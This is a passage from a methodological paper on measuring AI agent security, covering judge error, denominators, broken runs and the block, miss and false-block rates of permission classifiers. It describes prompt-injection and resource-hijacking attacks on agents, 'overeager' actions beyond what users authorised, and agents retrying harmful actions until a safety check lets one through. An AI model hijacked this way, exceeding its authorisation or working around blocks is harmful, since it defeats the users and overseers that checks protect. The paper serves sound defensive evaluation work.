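A well-written rule still needs someone to apply it, and most large evaluations leave that to a language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion, which is what an expert would decide under the written rule, from the judge's verdict, which only approximates it. Let α be the true attack success rate. Let TPR (true-positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR (false-positive rate) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. With one response per case, and a judge that errs equally often on every case, the expected result is:

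E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

The first term is the real successes that the judge catches, and the second is the false alarms. Two systems with the same α will therefore appear to differ if the judge makes different mistakes on each. In the example that Chouldechova and colleagues give, the true rate is 0.5 for both systems and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, yet one appears at 0.60 and the other at 0.46. Those figures fix the error rates:

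| | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The other | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The judge leans towards "harmful" on one system and "harmless" on the other, so reporting only that it is 80% accurate on both would hide the difference. An earlier jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite found such a difference in practice. Its judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks can cause the same problem, because some push a model into rambling or invented answers, which common judges tend to score as successful attacks.

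False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose System A's judge catches 90% of real failures but also fails 2% of the cases that should pass. Solving the formula for α gives:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.039 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 2.2%

That is about 10 cases out of 460, and about half of the 18 reported failures would be the judge's mistakes. With the same judge, a perfectly safe system would have an expected reported failure rate of 2%.

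If the judge gives a graded score, lowering the threshold raises both the TPR and the FPR, so the reported ASR goes up although the system has not changed. Evaluators should therefore choose the threshold before they see the results, and state it in the report.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. *MMSkillRisk* partly meets this standard. It hides the identity of the model being judged from its judge, a Gemini model. Human reviewers checked some runs from each of the nine combinations of model and agent software, and agreed with the judge on every one. But the paper describes the sample only as "a subset", and agreement on five cases would be much weaker evidence than agreement on fifty.

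### Labels that reverse the meaning

Even a careful reader can get the direction of a rate wrong. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) uses "ASR" for "Attack Safety Rate", the share of unsafe prompts that a model's own safeguards correctly block. It reports 0.216 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which means the model blocked about a fifth of the unsafe prompts and failed to block 78.4%. Anyone who took "ASR" to have its usual meaning, "attack success rate", would conclude that only about a fifth of the attacks succeeded.

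Subtracting the block rate from 100% doesn't quite give the usual ASR either. Aswal and Hudelot count refusals and irrelevant answers as blocked. An answer that engages with the prompt but contains nothing harmful would be neither a block nor a successful attack.

The word "success" causes similar trouble. In *MMSkillRisk*, a verdict of "success" means that the attack worked and the agent did badly, but a high "task success rate" means that the agent did its ordinary work well. A column headed "harmful action executed (lower is safer)" is harder to misread than one headed "ASR" or "success".

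### A rule written out in full

The following rule would produce System A's 3.9%. The list of harmful actions and the severity scale are invented, like the rest of the evaluation, and other agents would need their own.

> A case fails if System A executes at least one harmful action, whether or not the attacker asked for that action. An action is harmful if the judge rates its severity 2 or more on the attached scale from 0 to 4 and it sends the user's data to a recipient the user did not name, changes or deletes files unrelated to the task, or weakens a security setting. System A executes an action when it submits the action to a tool and the safety check does not block it, even if the action has no effect. Plans, quoted commands and blocked actions do not fail a case. A case still fails if a block comes after a harmful action has been executed. Each case has one attempt, but if the evaluators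 add more, a case fails if any attempt fails. The judge is a language model, and the report names its version. It reads the complete log without learning which system produced it. Two people who do not see its verdicts review every case it fails and 100 randomly chosen cases it passes. The report gives the number of errors they find in each group, separately for each system. A case is inconclusive if the attempt broke off or the log is incomplete, and the report lists any harmful action in an inconclusive case separately. Cases that are neither failures nor inconclusive pass. The evaluators fixed this rule before the first run, and if they change it, they judge every case again.

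The clause on inconclusive cases departs from *MMSkillRisk*, which counts a dangerous operation as a success even if the run then breaks off. That rule works with a fixed denominator of 108. If the denominator were evaluable cases, the rule would keep interrupted attempts that showed harm and drop those that didn't, which would raise the failure rate.

System A's evaluators should report the 41 cases with a harmful proposed action as well as the 18 failures in 460 evaluable cases. They can count both from the same logs.

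## Deciding which cases stay in the denominator

System A's evaluators planned 500 cases and got a verdict on 460. Under the failure rule, the other 40 are inconclusive, but the evaluators must still decide how to count them. Leaving them out gives a failure rate of 18 / 460 = 3.9%. Counting them as passes gives 18 / 500 = 3.6%, and counting them as failures gives 58 / 500 = 11.6%. Which choice is reasonable depends on why the 40 cases have no verdict.

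### Why a case has no verdict

Evaluators can exclude a run from the denominator if their own network connection drops, because the run provides no information about the agent. If the agent refuses the task or gives up early, they should keep the run, because customers would see the same behaviour.

Logs can make a service outage look like the model's own behaviour. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs of AI models against the same vulnerable system, with each run sorted into exactly one category. When the company hosting a model had an outage, the log could record the interrupted steps as refusals. A revision of the study added two categories to separate such outages from the model's own safety refusals. Other categories cover runs in which the model quit within three steps, declared the job finished too soon or reached the step limit.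 These runs belong in the denominator because they reflect the model's behaviour.

Requests can be rejected for mundane reasons. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Abdelmonaim Bounite and Zangir Iklassov explain why the server rejected every request in the four runs of Agent Security Bench (ASB) that received an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. ASB opens each conversation with two system messages, which the message formats of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B do not allow. Bounite and Iklassov meant these runs to test "delimiters", a defence that puts markers around the user's task, but mistakenly launched them without the adjustment these models need. The defence appeared to cut Qwen3.5-9B's ASR from 19.8% to zero, but in the corrected runs it cut the ASR by a little over 8 percentage points.

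A faulty test can also count attacks that never reached the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports an audit of a prompt-injection benchmark whose software planted an attack only if a text field in the test case matched one of four fixed phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks, the software planted nothing and gave no warning, but the benchmark counted each run as an attack trial. Under an accurate success rule, even an agent that obeyed every injected instruction could have failed only 4 of the 43 cases, or 9.3%. Before accepting a verdict, evaluators can check the log to confirm that the attack reached the agent.

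Cases where a content filter intervenes are harder to classify. In three ASB runs of Gemini 4 Argon, the provider's filter crashed the test program in 54 cases. ASB counted these as failed attacks, but Bounite and Iklassov count them as inconclusive. In the run with 16 such crashes, excluding them raises the ASR from 18.0% to 18.8%. Excluding them is right for a claim about the model. For a claim about the service customers buy, there is a fair argument for counting the attacks as stopped, because the filter is part of the product.

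The same question arises when a safety check breaks. *Beyond Direct Access* presents ResGate, a check against "resource hijacking", in which an attacker gets an agent to spend something valuable, such as computing time, on the attacker's behalf. A small language model extracts what resources a request would use, and fixed rules then allow or reject the request. If the extraction still fails after three retries, ResGate rejects the request and the case stays in the sample. Keeping the case is consistent with real use, where ResGate would also reject the request. On harmless tasks, the same failure counts as a false rejection. An error in the test software or the judge, however, makes a case non-evaluable.

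The benchmark in the *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audit counted some "file not found" errors as false rejections by the defence. These errors occurred because the benchmark's shared environment lacked files that some harmless tasks needed.

These defaults suit most evaluations:

| What happened | Belongs to | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The server rejected the request or the test software crashed | The test, unless the defence caused it | Repair and rerun, otherwise inconclusive |
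| The attack never arrived because of a bug | The test | Repair and rerun, otherwise inconclusive |
| The judge returned no score | The test | Judge the saved log again, otherwise inconclusive |
| The safety check timed out | The system | Whatever the system does in that event, block or allow |
| The agent reached a time or step limit | The system, if real use has the same limit | Apply the failure rule to what the agent had done by then |
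| The agent refused | The system | Pass on an attack, failure to help on a harmless task |
| The agent took no action | The system | Pass on an attack, with a separate count |

Evaluators who rerun cases should rerun every case with the same fault. If they rerun only those whose partial logs look bad, the reruns will improve the result without any change in the system.

### Bounds for the missing cases

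Let F be the number of failures, E the number of evaluable cases and U the number of inconclusive ones. The three possible rates are:

Inconclusive cases count as passes: F / (E + U)  
Inconclusive cases left out: F / E  
Inconclusive cases count as failures: (F + U) / (E + U)

The first and last rates are the lowest and highest that the planned cases could have produced. They differ by the inconclusive share, U / (E + U), which for System A is 40 / 500, or 8 percentage points. The middle rate is accurate if the inconclusive cases would have failed as often as the others. Readers can calculate all three rates if a report gives F, E and U. METR's three treatments of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs followed the same pattern.

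Unclear cases can easily be counted as passes without anyone noticing. *COPEX* (2026) is a benchmark of attacks that reach agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them to outside tools. Its language-model judge can return "success" or "detected", and is instructed to choose "detected" if neither clearly applies. The instructions also state that running out of turns is not a sign of detection. But with only two labels, readers can't tell from the results how many verdicts came from the default. A third label, "unclear", would let them calculate the bounds.

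For the four ASB runs with no accepted requests, the bounds are 0% and 100%. The delimiters defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B is a more interesting case because only part of the run broke. The server rejected 71 of the 400 cases at one seed (a setting that fixes the random choices in a run), and the attack succeeded in 120 of the other 329:

| Treatment of the 71 rejected cases | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
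| Failed attacks (ASB's scoring) | 120 / 400 | 30.0% |
| Left out | 120 / 329 | 36.5% |
| Successful attacks | 191 / 400 | 47.8% |

Without the defence, the server rejected only 4 cases, so the bounds are much closer together, at 30.5% and 31.5%. Given both sets of bounds, the defence could have lowered the ASR by up to 1.5 points or raised it by up to about 17, so the bounds alone don't show whether it helped.

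In a tipping-point analysis, statisticians work out how unusual the missing cases would have to be to change the conclusion, then judge whether that is plausible. Here, the defence would have left the ASR no higher than before only if the attack had succeeded in at most 6 of the 71 rejected cases (8%), even with the undefended rate at its upper bound. The attack succeeded in 36.5% of the cases that did run.

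The rejected cases don't look unusual. On the 320 cases shared by the defended and undefended runs, the ASR was 30.3% without the defence and 35.6% with it. The undefended counts imply that, without the defence, the attack succeeded at a similar rate in the rejected cases, roughly a third. That makes 35.6% a reasonable estimate, although the defence could have affected the rejected cases differently. Bounite and Iklassov don't attribute the rise to the defence. They calculate that irrelevant details of the runs, such as the order in which the agent sees its tools, could in the worst case account for a difference of 9.7 points.

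### When the agent does nothing

An agent that runs properly but never calls a tool is different from a rejected request. The evaluators have measured it, and the attack has failed, so the case stays in the denominator. Yet an agent that does nothing is also useless, and a defence can lower the ASR just by making the agent inactive. Bounite and Iklassov therefore report two more rates. One is the *action rate*, the percentage of cases in which the agent calls a tool at least once. The other is the ASR among these acting cases. An attack on ASB can succeed only through a tool call, so:

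ASR = action rate × ASR among acting cases

Two defences both lowered the ASR but look very different once it is split this way. "Instructional prevention" wraps a warning around the user's task.

| Agent and defence | Action rate | ASR among acting cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, undefended | 94.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, instructional prevention | 40.8% | 11.9% | 4.9% |
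| Qwen3.5-9B, undefended | 80.8% | 24.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 44.2% | 26.0% | 11.5% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, the fall in the action rate accounts for the whole reduction in overall ASR. If the ASR among acting cases had stayed at 24.5%, the overall ASR would have dropped to 10.8%, slightly below its actual value. With Qwen3-8B, delimiters instead raised the action rate from 50.2% to 82.5% and the ASR among acting cases from 19.4% to 33.6%, which raised the overall ASR by 18 points.

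For Mistral-Nemo-12B, both the action rate and the ASR among acting cases fell, and there is no single correct way to divide the 26-point drop between them. If the action rate is lowered first, with the ASR among acting cases held at 32.8%, it accounts for about 18 points. If it is lowered second, it accounts for only about 6. The individual cases are easier to interpret. The defence stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it, and in 76 of them (69%) the defended agent called no tool and answered each step with a written plan instead.

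Task success is a useful check on such results. Under instructional prevention, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on its ordinary tasks fell from 50.5% to 17.0%, a drop that the ASR doesn't show. Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate stayed at 2.3%, but it was already too low to fall much.

Inaction can also distort comparisons between models by making one look safer. In *Beyond Direct Access*, resource hijacking succeeded in 89.6% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 70.0% with Gemini-3.5-Flash, but safety-related responses accounted for 50.7% of the failed attacks on GPT-5.5 and only 4.8% of those on Gemini. In 83.3% of the failed attacks on Gemini, the agent neither used the resource nor clearly objected on safety grounds. As a share of all evaluable cases, GPT-5.5 resisted for safety reasons in about 5% and Gemini in about 1%.

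### Why conditional rates are hard to compare

The defence partly determines which cases the agent acts in, so the ASR among those cases can't simply be treated as the agent's level of security with inaction removed.

Suppose an undefended agent acts in all 100 cases and the attack succeeds in 20. A defence then makes the agent stop in 50 cases where the attack would have failed anyway. The same 20 attacks succeed, but the ASR among cases where the agent acts rises from 20% to 40%. If the 50 stopped cases had instead included all 20 successes, the rate would have fallen to zero. The agent has not become better or worse at resisting attacks while it works in either example.

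Qwen3.5-9B's rate stayed nearly constant despite a change of this kind. Delimiters stopped 55 attacks that had succeeded without the defence, and the agent called a tool in 23 of those cases. Based on the totals, about 22 other attacks succeeded only with the defence. The two rates of roughly 25% therefore come from sets of 79 and 46 successful attacks that share only about 24 cases.

On *SkillSafetyBench*, conditioning on task success reverses the order of two agents:

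| Agent | ASR, all cases | ASR among completed tasks | Attack succeeded and task completed, out of all 155 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 23 / 66 = 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 12 / 27 = 44.4% | 7.7% |

The middle column is useful to a user who has just received finished work and wants to know whether the agent also did something harmful along the way. It doesn't show that MiniMax-M2.7 is the more vulnerable model. MiniMax-M2.7 completed 27 tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 66, and the two sets of tasks may differ in how easy they are to attack. With only 27 tasks, two fewer successful attacks would also have lowered MiniMax-M2.7's rate to 37%.

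The attack affects which tasks the agent completes. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% under attack. The condition "task completed" therefore depends partly on what the benchmark is trying to measure.

The last column of the table avoids the problem by keeping all 155 cases in the denominator. Evaluators who want a rate among only the completed cases, or only the cases in which the agent acted, should publish it next to the rate among all cases. When they compare a defended agent with an undefended one, they can also restrict both rates to cases in which both agents acted.

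### What clinical trials do about interruptions

Some patients in a drug trial stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die, and those who stop may well differ from those who continue. The traditional approach is the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers analyse all patients in the group to which the trial assigned them and keep following them whether or not they stay on the treatment. The reason, according to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US regulator's edition of an international guideline, is that random assignment balances the groups, and leaving out patients, or even some of their measurements, can weaken that balance.

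The guideline is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), or E9(R1), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for testing medicines. Under E9(R1), trial designers should define, before the trial starts, the effect they want to estimate, including how to handle events that interrupt the treatment.

The FDA distinguishes such "intercurrent events" from missing data. A cancer patient who switches treatments has had an intercurrent event, and the researchers must decide what it means for their question. If the trial ends before a patient has any outcome, the data are missing, and the researchers need a statistical method to handle the gap. An outage that hits defended and undefended runs alike causes missing data. Mistral-Nemo-12B's 71 rejections are closer to intercurrent events, because the defence seems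 to have caused nearly all of them.

E9(R1) sets out five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to the 71 rejected cases, each answers a different question:

| Strategy | Question | ASR with delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often does the attack succeed if someone deploys the defence, rejections included? | 30.0% |
| Composite variable | How often does the attack succeed or the run break? | 47.8% |
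| Hypothetical | How often would the attack succeed if the server accepted every request? | Between 30.0% and 47.8%, or 36.5% if the rejected cases resemble the others |
| Principal stratum | How often does it succeed in cases that the server accepts with and without the defence? | About 35.6%, from the 320 cases |
| While on treatment | How often had it succeeded before any rejection? | 30.0%, because ASB recorded no success in a rejected case |

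The first row is the best argument for ASB's scoring. If someone deployed this model with this defence and changed nothing, the same kind of request would fail, along with any attack in it. But the user's tasks would fail too, and a developer who noticed would repair the message format. The hypothetical question is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the defence. A team that can't change the format would want the first row and the number of tasks lost.

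The analogy with clinical trials has limits, some of which favour the evaluator. A patient usually receives only one treatment, so nobody can observe directly which patients would have stayed in the trial under both. An evaluator can run the same case with and without the defence and check whether it stays in the denominator both times, although the answer is approximate because an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs. The evaluator can also rerun a case that crashed, whereas a trial cannot repeat a year of a patient's data that was lost.

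Other differences between clinical trials and AI evaluations call for more caution. Under intention-to-treat, researchers keep following patients who stop treatment, so that there is an outcome to analyse. A rejected request has no later outcome, so researchers who keep it in the denominator must still decide how to count it in the numerator. Counting a patient who drops out as a treatment failure makes the drug look worse, whereas ASB counts a broken run as a failed attack, which makes the defence look better. Keeping every case in the denominator is therefore cautious only if the missing cases count against the drug or defence being tested.

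### Cases selected before the test

Evaluators can also narrow the denominator before they test a defence. *Beyond Direct Access* uses three denominators for ResGate:

- The interception rate is out of 750 attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended agent.
- The false-rejection rate is out of 900 authorised tasks.
- The final ASR is out of all evaluable attack cases, of which there were about 892, since the 750 successes were 84.1% of them.

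Starting from successful attacks makes sense for an interception rate, because a check can't prevent harm that wasn't going to happen. The final ASR also counts attacks that fail without the check, so it understates the miss rate. ResGate lowered the average ASR from 84.1% to 23.6%, which means it intercepted about 72% of the 750 attacks that succeeded without it and missed about 28%. The 23.6% is lower than the miss rate because its denominator includes about 142 attacks that failed without ResGate.

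ResGate's published percentages also fit a slightly different denominator from the stated one. The attack success rates for the six resource types all match whole numbers of attacks out of 150 per type, or 900 in total, although some of those 900 cases were not evaluable. The choice of denominator changes the overall rate by only about 0.2 points here, but it would matter more in an evaluation with many broken runs.

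The final ASR also depends on earlier outcomes, because it counts every attack that ResGate didn't intercept as a success and every attack that failed in the first run as a failure. The agent's answers vary between runs, so some of the first group would probably fail on another try and some of the second would succeed. These errors push the ASR in opposite directions, and only new runs of all the cases would show which is larger.

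Selection causes a larger error when evaluators rerun the selected cases with a defence and count how many attacks now fail. In ASB's results for Llama-3.1-8B without any defence, the attack succeeded in 145 of 400 cases at one seed. At another seed, 59 of the 400 verdicts were different, although the agent and the attack were the same. The ASR varied by no more than 5 points across seeds, so between 20 and 39 of the 145 successes must have become failures. An evaluator who had selected those 145 cases and rerun them at the second seed with a defence that did nothing would have credited it with stopping 14% to 27% of attacks.

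ResGate's interception rate avoids this error because it counts ResGate's own decisions to block. Evaluators who can count only outcomes should rerun the selected cases both with and without the defence and compare the results.

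## Counting evaluated and blocked events

When the evaluators measured ResGate's interception rate, they already knew which 750 attacks it should stop. In ordinary use, a safety check's log shows how many actions the check judged and how many it blocked, but not which ones it should have blocked. For System A, the block rate is 230 / 4,600 = 5.0%.

That 5.0% block rate depends on what the agent proposed, which proposals the check evaluated and how many of those it classified correctly, so it is neither a safety rate nor an error rate. A perfect check would also block 5.0% if exactly 230 of the 4,600 actions were harmful, and a useless check would have the same rate if it blocked 230 harmless actions and allowed all 55 harmful ones.

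Let h be the share of evaluated events that are harmful, m the miss rate among them and f the false-block rate. Then:

Block rate = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

For System A, h is 55 / 4,600, or 1.2%. Correct blocks contribute 1.0 percentage point to the block rate and false blocks contribute the other 4.0, so someone monitoring the rate for signs of danger would mostly see the check's mistakes. If the agent stopped proposing harmful actions, the block rate would fall only to 4.0%, and if it proposed twice as many, the rate would rise only to about 6%.

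*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Uber runs on the requests its agents receive and the answers they give. Uber monitors how often the check allows or blocks these, but Pal and colleagues warn that the resulting rates "are not themselves estimates" of false-positive or false-negative rates. To estimate those, someone has to establish independently which interactions the check should have blocked.

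The term "block rate" can be misleading. Anthropic's August announcement uses it for the share of dangerous commands that auto mode caught in the study with 1,053 testers. This share equals 100% minus the miss rate.

### Five rates from one log

Once the evaluators have labelled every action, they can calculate five rates from the same log. System A's check evaluated 4,600 actions, of which 55 were harmful and 4,545 were harmless. It blocked 230 of them, 46 harmful and 184 harmless.

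| Rate | System A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 230 / 4,600 = 5.0% | How often does the check interrupt the agent? |
| Miss rate, evaluated events | 9 / 55 = 16.4% | How often does the check allow a harmful action that it judges? |
| Miss rate, all events | 23 / 69 = 33.3% | How often does a harmful proposal go ahead? |
| False-block rate | 184 / 4,545 = 4.0% | How often does the check stop a harmless action that it judges? |
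| Correct share of blocks | 46 / 230 = 20.0% | How likely is it that a given block was right? |

The last two rows are based on the same 184 mistakes. A vendor could report them as 4% of harmless actions, and a user who reads through the blocks as four out of five blocks.

The two miss rates differ because the check judged only 55 of the 69 harmful proposals. That share, 79.7%, is the check's *coverage* of harmful actions:

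Miss rate over all events = 1 − coverage × (1 − miss rate over evaluated events)

A team improving the classifier needs the 16.4%, since the classifier can't catch an action it never receives, while a customer needs the 33.3%. Even a perfect classifier would leave 14 of the 69 harmful actions (20.3%) unblocked, so System A's developer may gain more from wider coverage than from a better classifier. Coverage of all actions (4,600 / 6,900, or 66.7%) is a poor substitute for coverage of harmful actions, because a check may well concentrate on the riskier ones.

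In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's permission classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests. The miss rate was 81.0% (115 of 142) over all consequential harmful actions and 70.3% (64 of 91) over those the classifier judged. They consider neither figure comparable with Anthropic's own.

### Which harmless events

Readers can learn little about false blocks from a miss rate. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested checks that run just before an agent's change reaches a database, in case the data has changed since the agent read it. They ran each check on 3,520 scripted decisions. Three of the checks allowed no unsafe changes. But in the 1,600 decisions where something had changed without making the agent's action unsafe, one of the three blocked every action, another blocked 80% and the third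 blocked none.

The strictest check blocked all 1,600 decisions with a harmless change, a false-block rate of 100%. It allowed the other 320 harmless decisions, which involved no change, so its false-block rate across all harmless actions is 1,600 / 1,920 = 83%. Zheng and colleagues also report the false blocks as a share of all 3,520 decisions, which gives 45.5%.

The perfect miss rates have a limited base too, because they cover only the hazards that Zheng and colleagues wrote the conditions for. Of five further hazards, the check with no false blocks missed all five, and the other two checks missed two each.

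A false-block rate also depends on the setting used. *Parallax* (2026) reports that a check on agents' actions blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting and 18 of the 50 (36%) in its maximum-security setting. The paper also describes the false-positive rate as "structurally 0%" on conversational turns where the agent has no tools and so proposes no actions. That rate is actually 0/0, although these turns do belong in a count of how often users are interrupted.

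### Finding out which blocks were right

Labelling the blocked actions is manageable because there are usually few of them. It gives the share of blocks that were correct but not the miss rate, since the misses are among the actions the check allowed.

Suppose System A's evaluators labeled all 230 blocked actions and a random 500 of the 4,370 that the check judged and allowed. Only 9 of those 4,370 are harmful, so the sample would contain about one on average. Each harmful action in the sample represents 8.74 in the full set. The evaluators would estimate a miss rate of 0% if they found no harmful actions in the sample, 16% if they found one, and 28% if they found two.

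Uber's procedure gets more information from the same reviewing effort. A stronger model reads each sampled interaction and a description of the agent's purpose, without seeing the check's decision, and predicts whether the check should allow the interaction. Independent reviewers then decide the cases where the model and the check disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake. Anyone who calculates a rate from these reviewed cases has to weight them, because disagreements are heavily over-represented.

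Reviewers also need a rule for labelling mixed items. Pal and colleagues' benchmark contains 180 messages that combine a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data elsewhere. The check blocked 92.2% of them. Its false-block rate is 3.6% (about 36 of 1,004) if these messages should be blocked, and 17.1% (about 202 of 1,184) if they should be approved. The labelling rule changes both the numerator and the denominator, even though the check's decisions stay the same.

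### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the permission classifier on three separate sets of actions. The classifier first runs a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders only the actions the filter flagged. The slower stage can remove blocks but not add them, so it lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate.

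| Test set | Items | Measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 52 examples come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might do better or worse on those.

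With both stages, the percentages correspond to about 40 false blocks, 9 missed overeager actions and 57 missed leaks. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, since 3 misses would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.)

Adding up the errors gives 106 out of 11,052, an apparent accuracy of 99.0%. Harmless calls make up 90.5% of the pool only because Anthropic happened to collect 10,000 of them, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy in real use. A check that allowed every call would score 90.5% on this pool. In real use, where dangerous calls are presumably much rarer, such a check could score higher than Anthropic's classifier. If 1 call in 10,000 were dangerous, allowing everything would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with about 99.6% for the classifier.

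Pooling only the two miss rates doesn't work either. It gives 66 / 1,052 = 6.3%, close to the rate for synthetic leaks because there are 19 times as many of them as real examples. The 17% comes from the fewest examples, but they are real, and Anthropic treats it as "the honest number" for the remaining risk.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) shows that a pooled accuracy can obscure large differences between types of task. The benchmark has 324 proposed actions by agents that operate a computer, and the best check classified 79.9% of them correctly. It was right on all 49 actions from ordinary tasks but on only half of the 58 from tasks with a built-in hazard. When the same check supervised an agent on 45 such hazardous tasks, the number the agent completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

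Anthropic reports a false-block rate of 0.4% but doesn't explain how it established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If nobody labelled them, the 0.4% is strictly a block rate, and some of the roughly 40 blocks may have been correct. False blocks can't outnumber total blocks, so the false-block rate would be at most very slightly above 0.4%.

In its August announcement, Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples and Anthropic strengthened it. The 7% does not show an improvement on the earlier 17%, because the two rates come from different test sets. Anthropic also says that the 7% should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic.

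### What a 0.4% false-block rate means in use

A single call is rarely what a user cares about. If each checked call has an independent 0.4% chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in a session of 200 checked calls is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 = 55%

The expected number of false blocks is 0.8 per session. Real calls are not independent, because an agent that triggers one false block may repeat similar commands. The true share of sessions with a false block is therefore probably below the 55% that independence would give. The 200 calls include only those the classifier judges, and operations such as reading a file go ahead without it.

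After a false block, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task, so the block typically results in one retry. Anthropic acknowledges that a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false block ended the session.

The same arithmetic applies to a claim about one of Anthropic's customers, the payroll company Gusto. About 10% of Gusto's sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would account for that 10% if every session had about 26 checked calls. The classifier may have performed better than that, but the share of sessions with a block doesn't show how many blocks were useful and how many were mistaken.

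The correct share of blocks depends on how common danger is. Suppose 1 checked call in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented share, since Anthropic doesn't publish one), and that the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-block rate both hold for the same traffic. Out of a million calls:

- 100 are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 83 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier blocks about 4,000 of them.

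Of the 4,083 blocks, 83 are correct, or about 2%. With the same classifier, that share would be 17% if 1 call in 1,000 were dangerous and 68% if 1 in 100 were. Someone who reviewed the blocks in the first case might conclude that the classifier was nearly worthless, although it had stopped 83 of 100 dangerous calls.

Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Blocking about 48 harmless actions for every dangerous one is worthwhile if each block delays work by a few seconds and the dangerous action would have deleted a production database, but not if each block requires a person's attention and the harm is easy to undo.

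### Retries after a block

An agent often retries after a block, and each retry adds an event to the log. If an agent proposes the same harmful email five times and the check blocks it each time, the log has five harmful proposals and five correct blocks. The agent had only one harmful intention, meaning the effect that a group of actions would have, regardless of what goes on inside the model. A persistent agent can therefore make a check look busier and more accurate than a cautious agent would.

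The number of retries depends partly on the message the agent receives. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions from four small models in 1,839 cases where no retry could be safe, and varied the explanation. When they told the models only that the data had changed, and supplied a possibly outdated copy, the models tried again in 48.2% of cases. Supplying the current data instead reduced this to 26.6%. Telling the models that a required condition had failed, again with the current data, reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. If the check stopped every retry, the same 1,839 original actions would lead to about 2,725 blocks with the vaguest message and about 1,868 with the most specific.

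Limits on retries also affect the number of blocks. Anthropic hands the session to a person after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, or ends it if no person is available. A product with a limit of 10 in a row could log many more blocks for the same behaviour. Two block counts are therefore hard to compare unless both reports give the limit and the wording of the message.

Evaluators can solve most of this by linking each retry to the intention behind the first proposal. Some of these links are built into the tests by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan. After a block, the agent revises its proposal while the computer stays in the same state, so all the proposals made in that state can share a label. The agent gets at most three proposals, after which the run ends and counts as unsuccessful.

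Most agents can take other actions between attempts, so their evaluators need a rule for grouping attempts by content. They can record an intention number for each harmful proposal, along with its target and the effect it would have. A later action gets the same number if it would have the same effect on the same target, even if the agent uses a different tool or wording. Otherwise it gets a new number. Each group should include actions that the check never judged. Deciding whether two actions have the same effect takes judgement, so a second reader should check a sample of the groupings.

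Suppose System A's evaluators apply this rule and find that the 55 harmful actions the check judged belong to 33 intentions. Each of the 9 allowed actions belongs to a different intention, and for 5 of these intentions the check had blocked an earlier try. For simplicity, suppose also that none of the 14 unjudged harmful actions was a retry.

| Miss rate, evaluated events | Calculation | Result |
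|---|---|---|
| First proposals only | 4 / 33 | 12.1% |
| All proposals | 9 / 55 | 16.4% |
| Intentions with at least one allowed proposal | 9 / 33 | 27.3% |

The first row is the best basis for comparing checks across agents, because the agent's persistence can't affect it. The last row is closest to what a user would experience. A report that gives only the middle row leaves out how often the check blocked a harmful action and then allowed it on a later try, which happened for 5 of the 33 intentions.

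Retries also distort the count of false blocks. If the check stops a harmless command three times before the agent gives up, the log has three false blocks, but the user has lost one piece of work. If the check allows the second try, the log has one false block and one correct decision, and the user has lost only a little time. The same grouping separates these cases, so evaluators can report how many harmless intentions the check blocked at least once and how many the agent never completed.

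## Comparing two systems on the same cases

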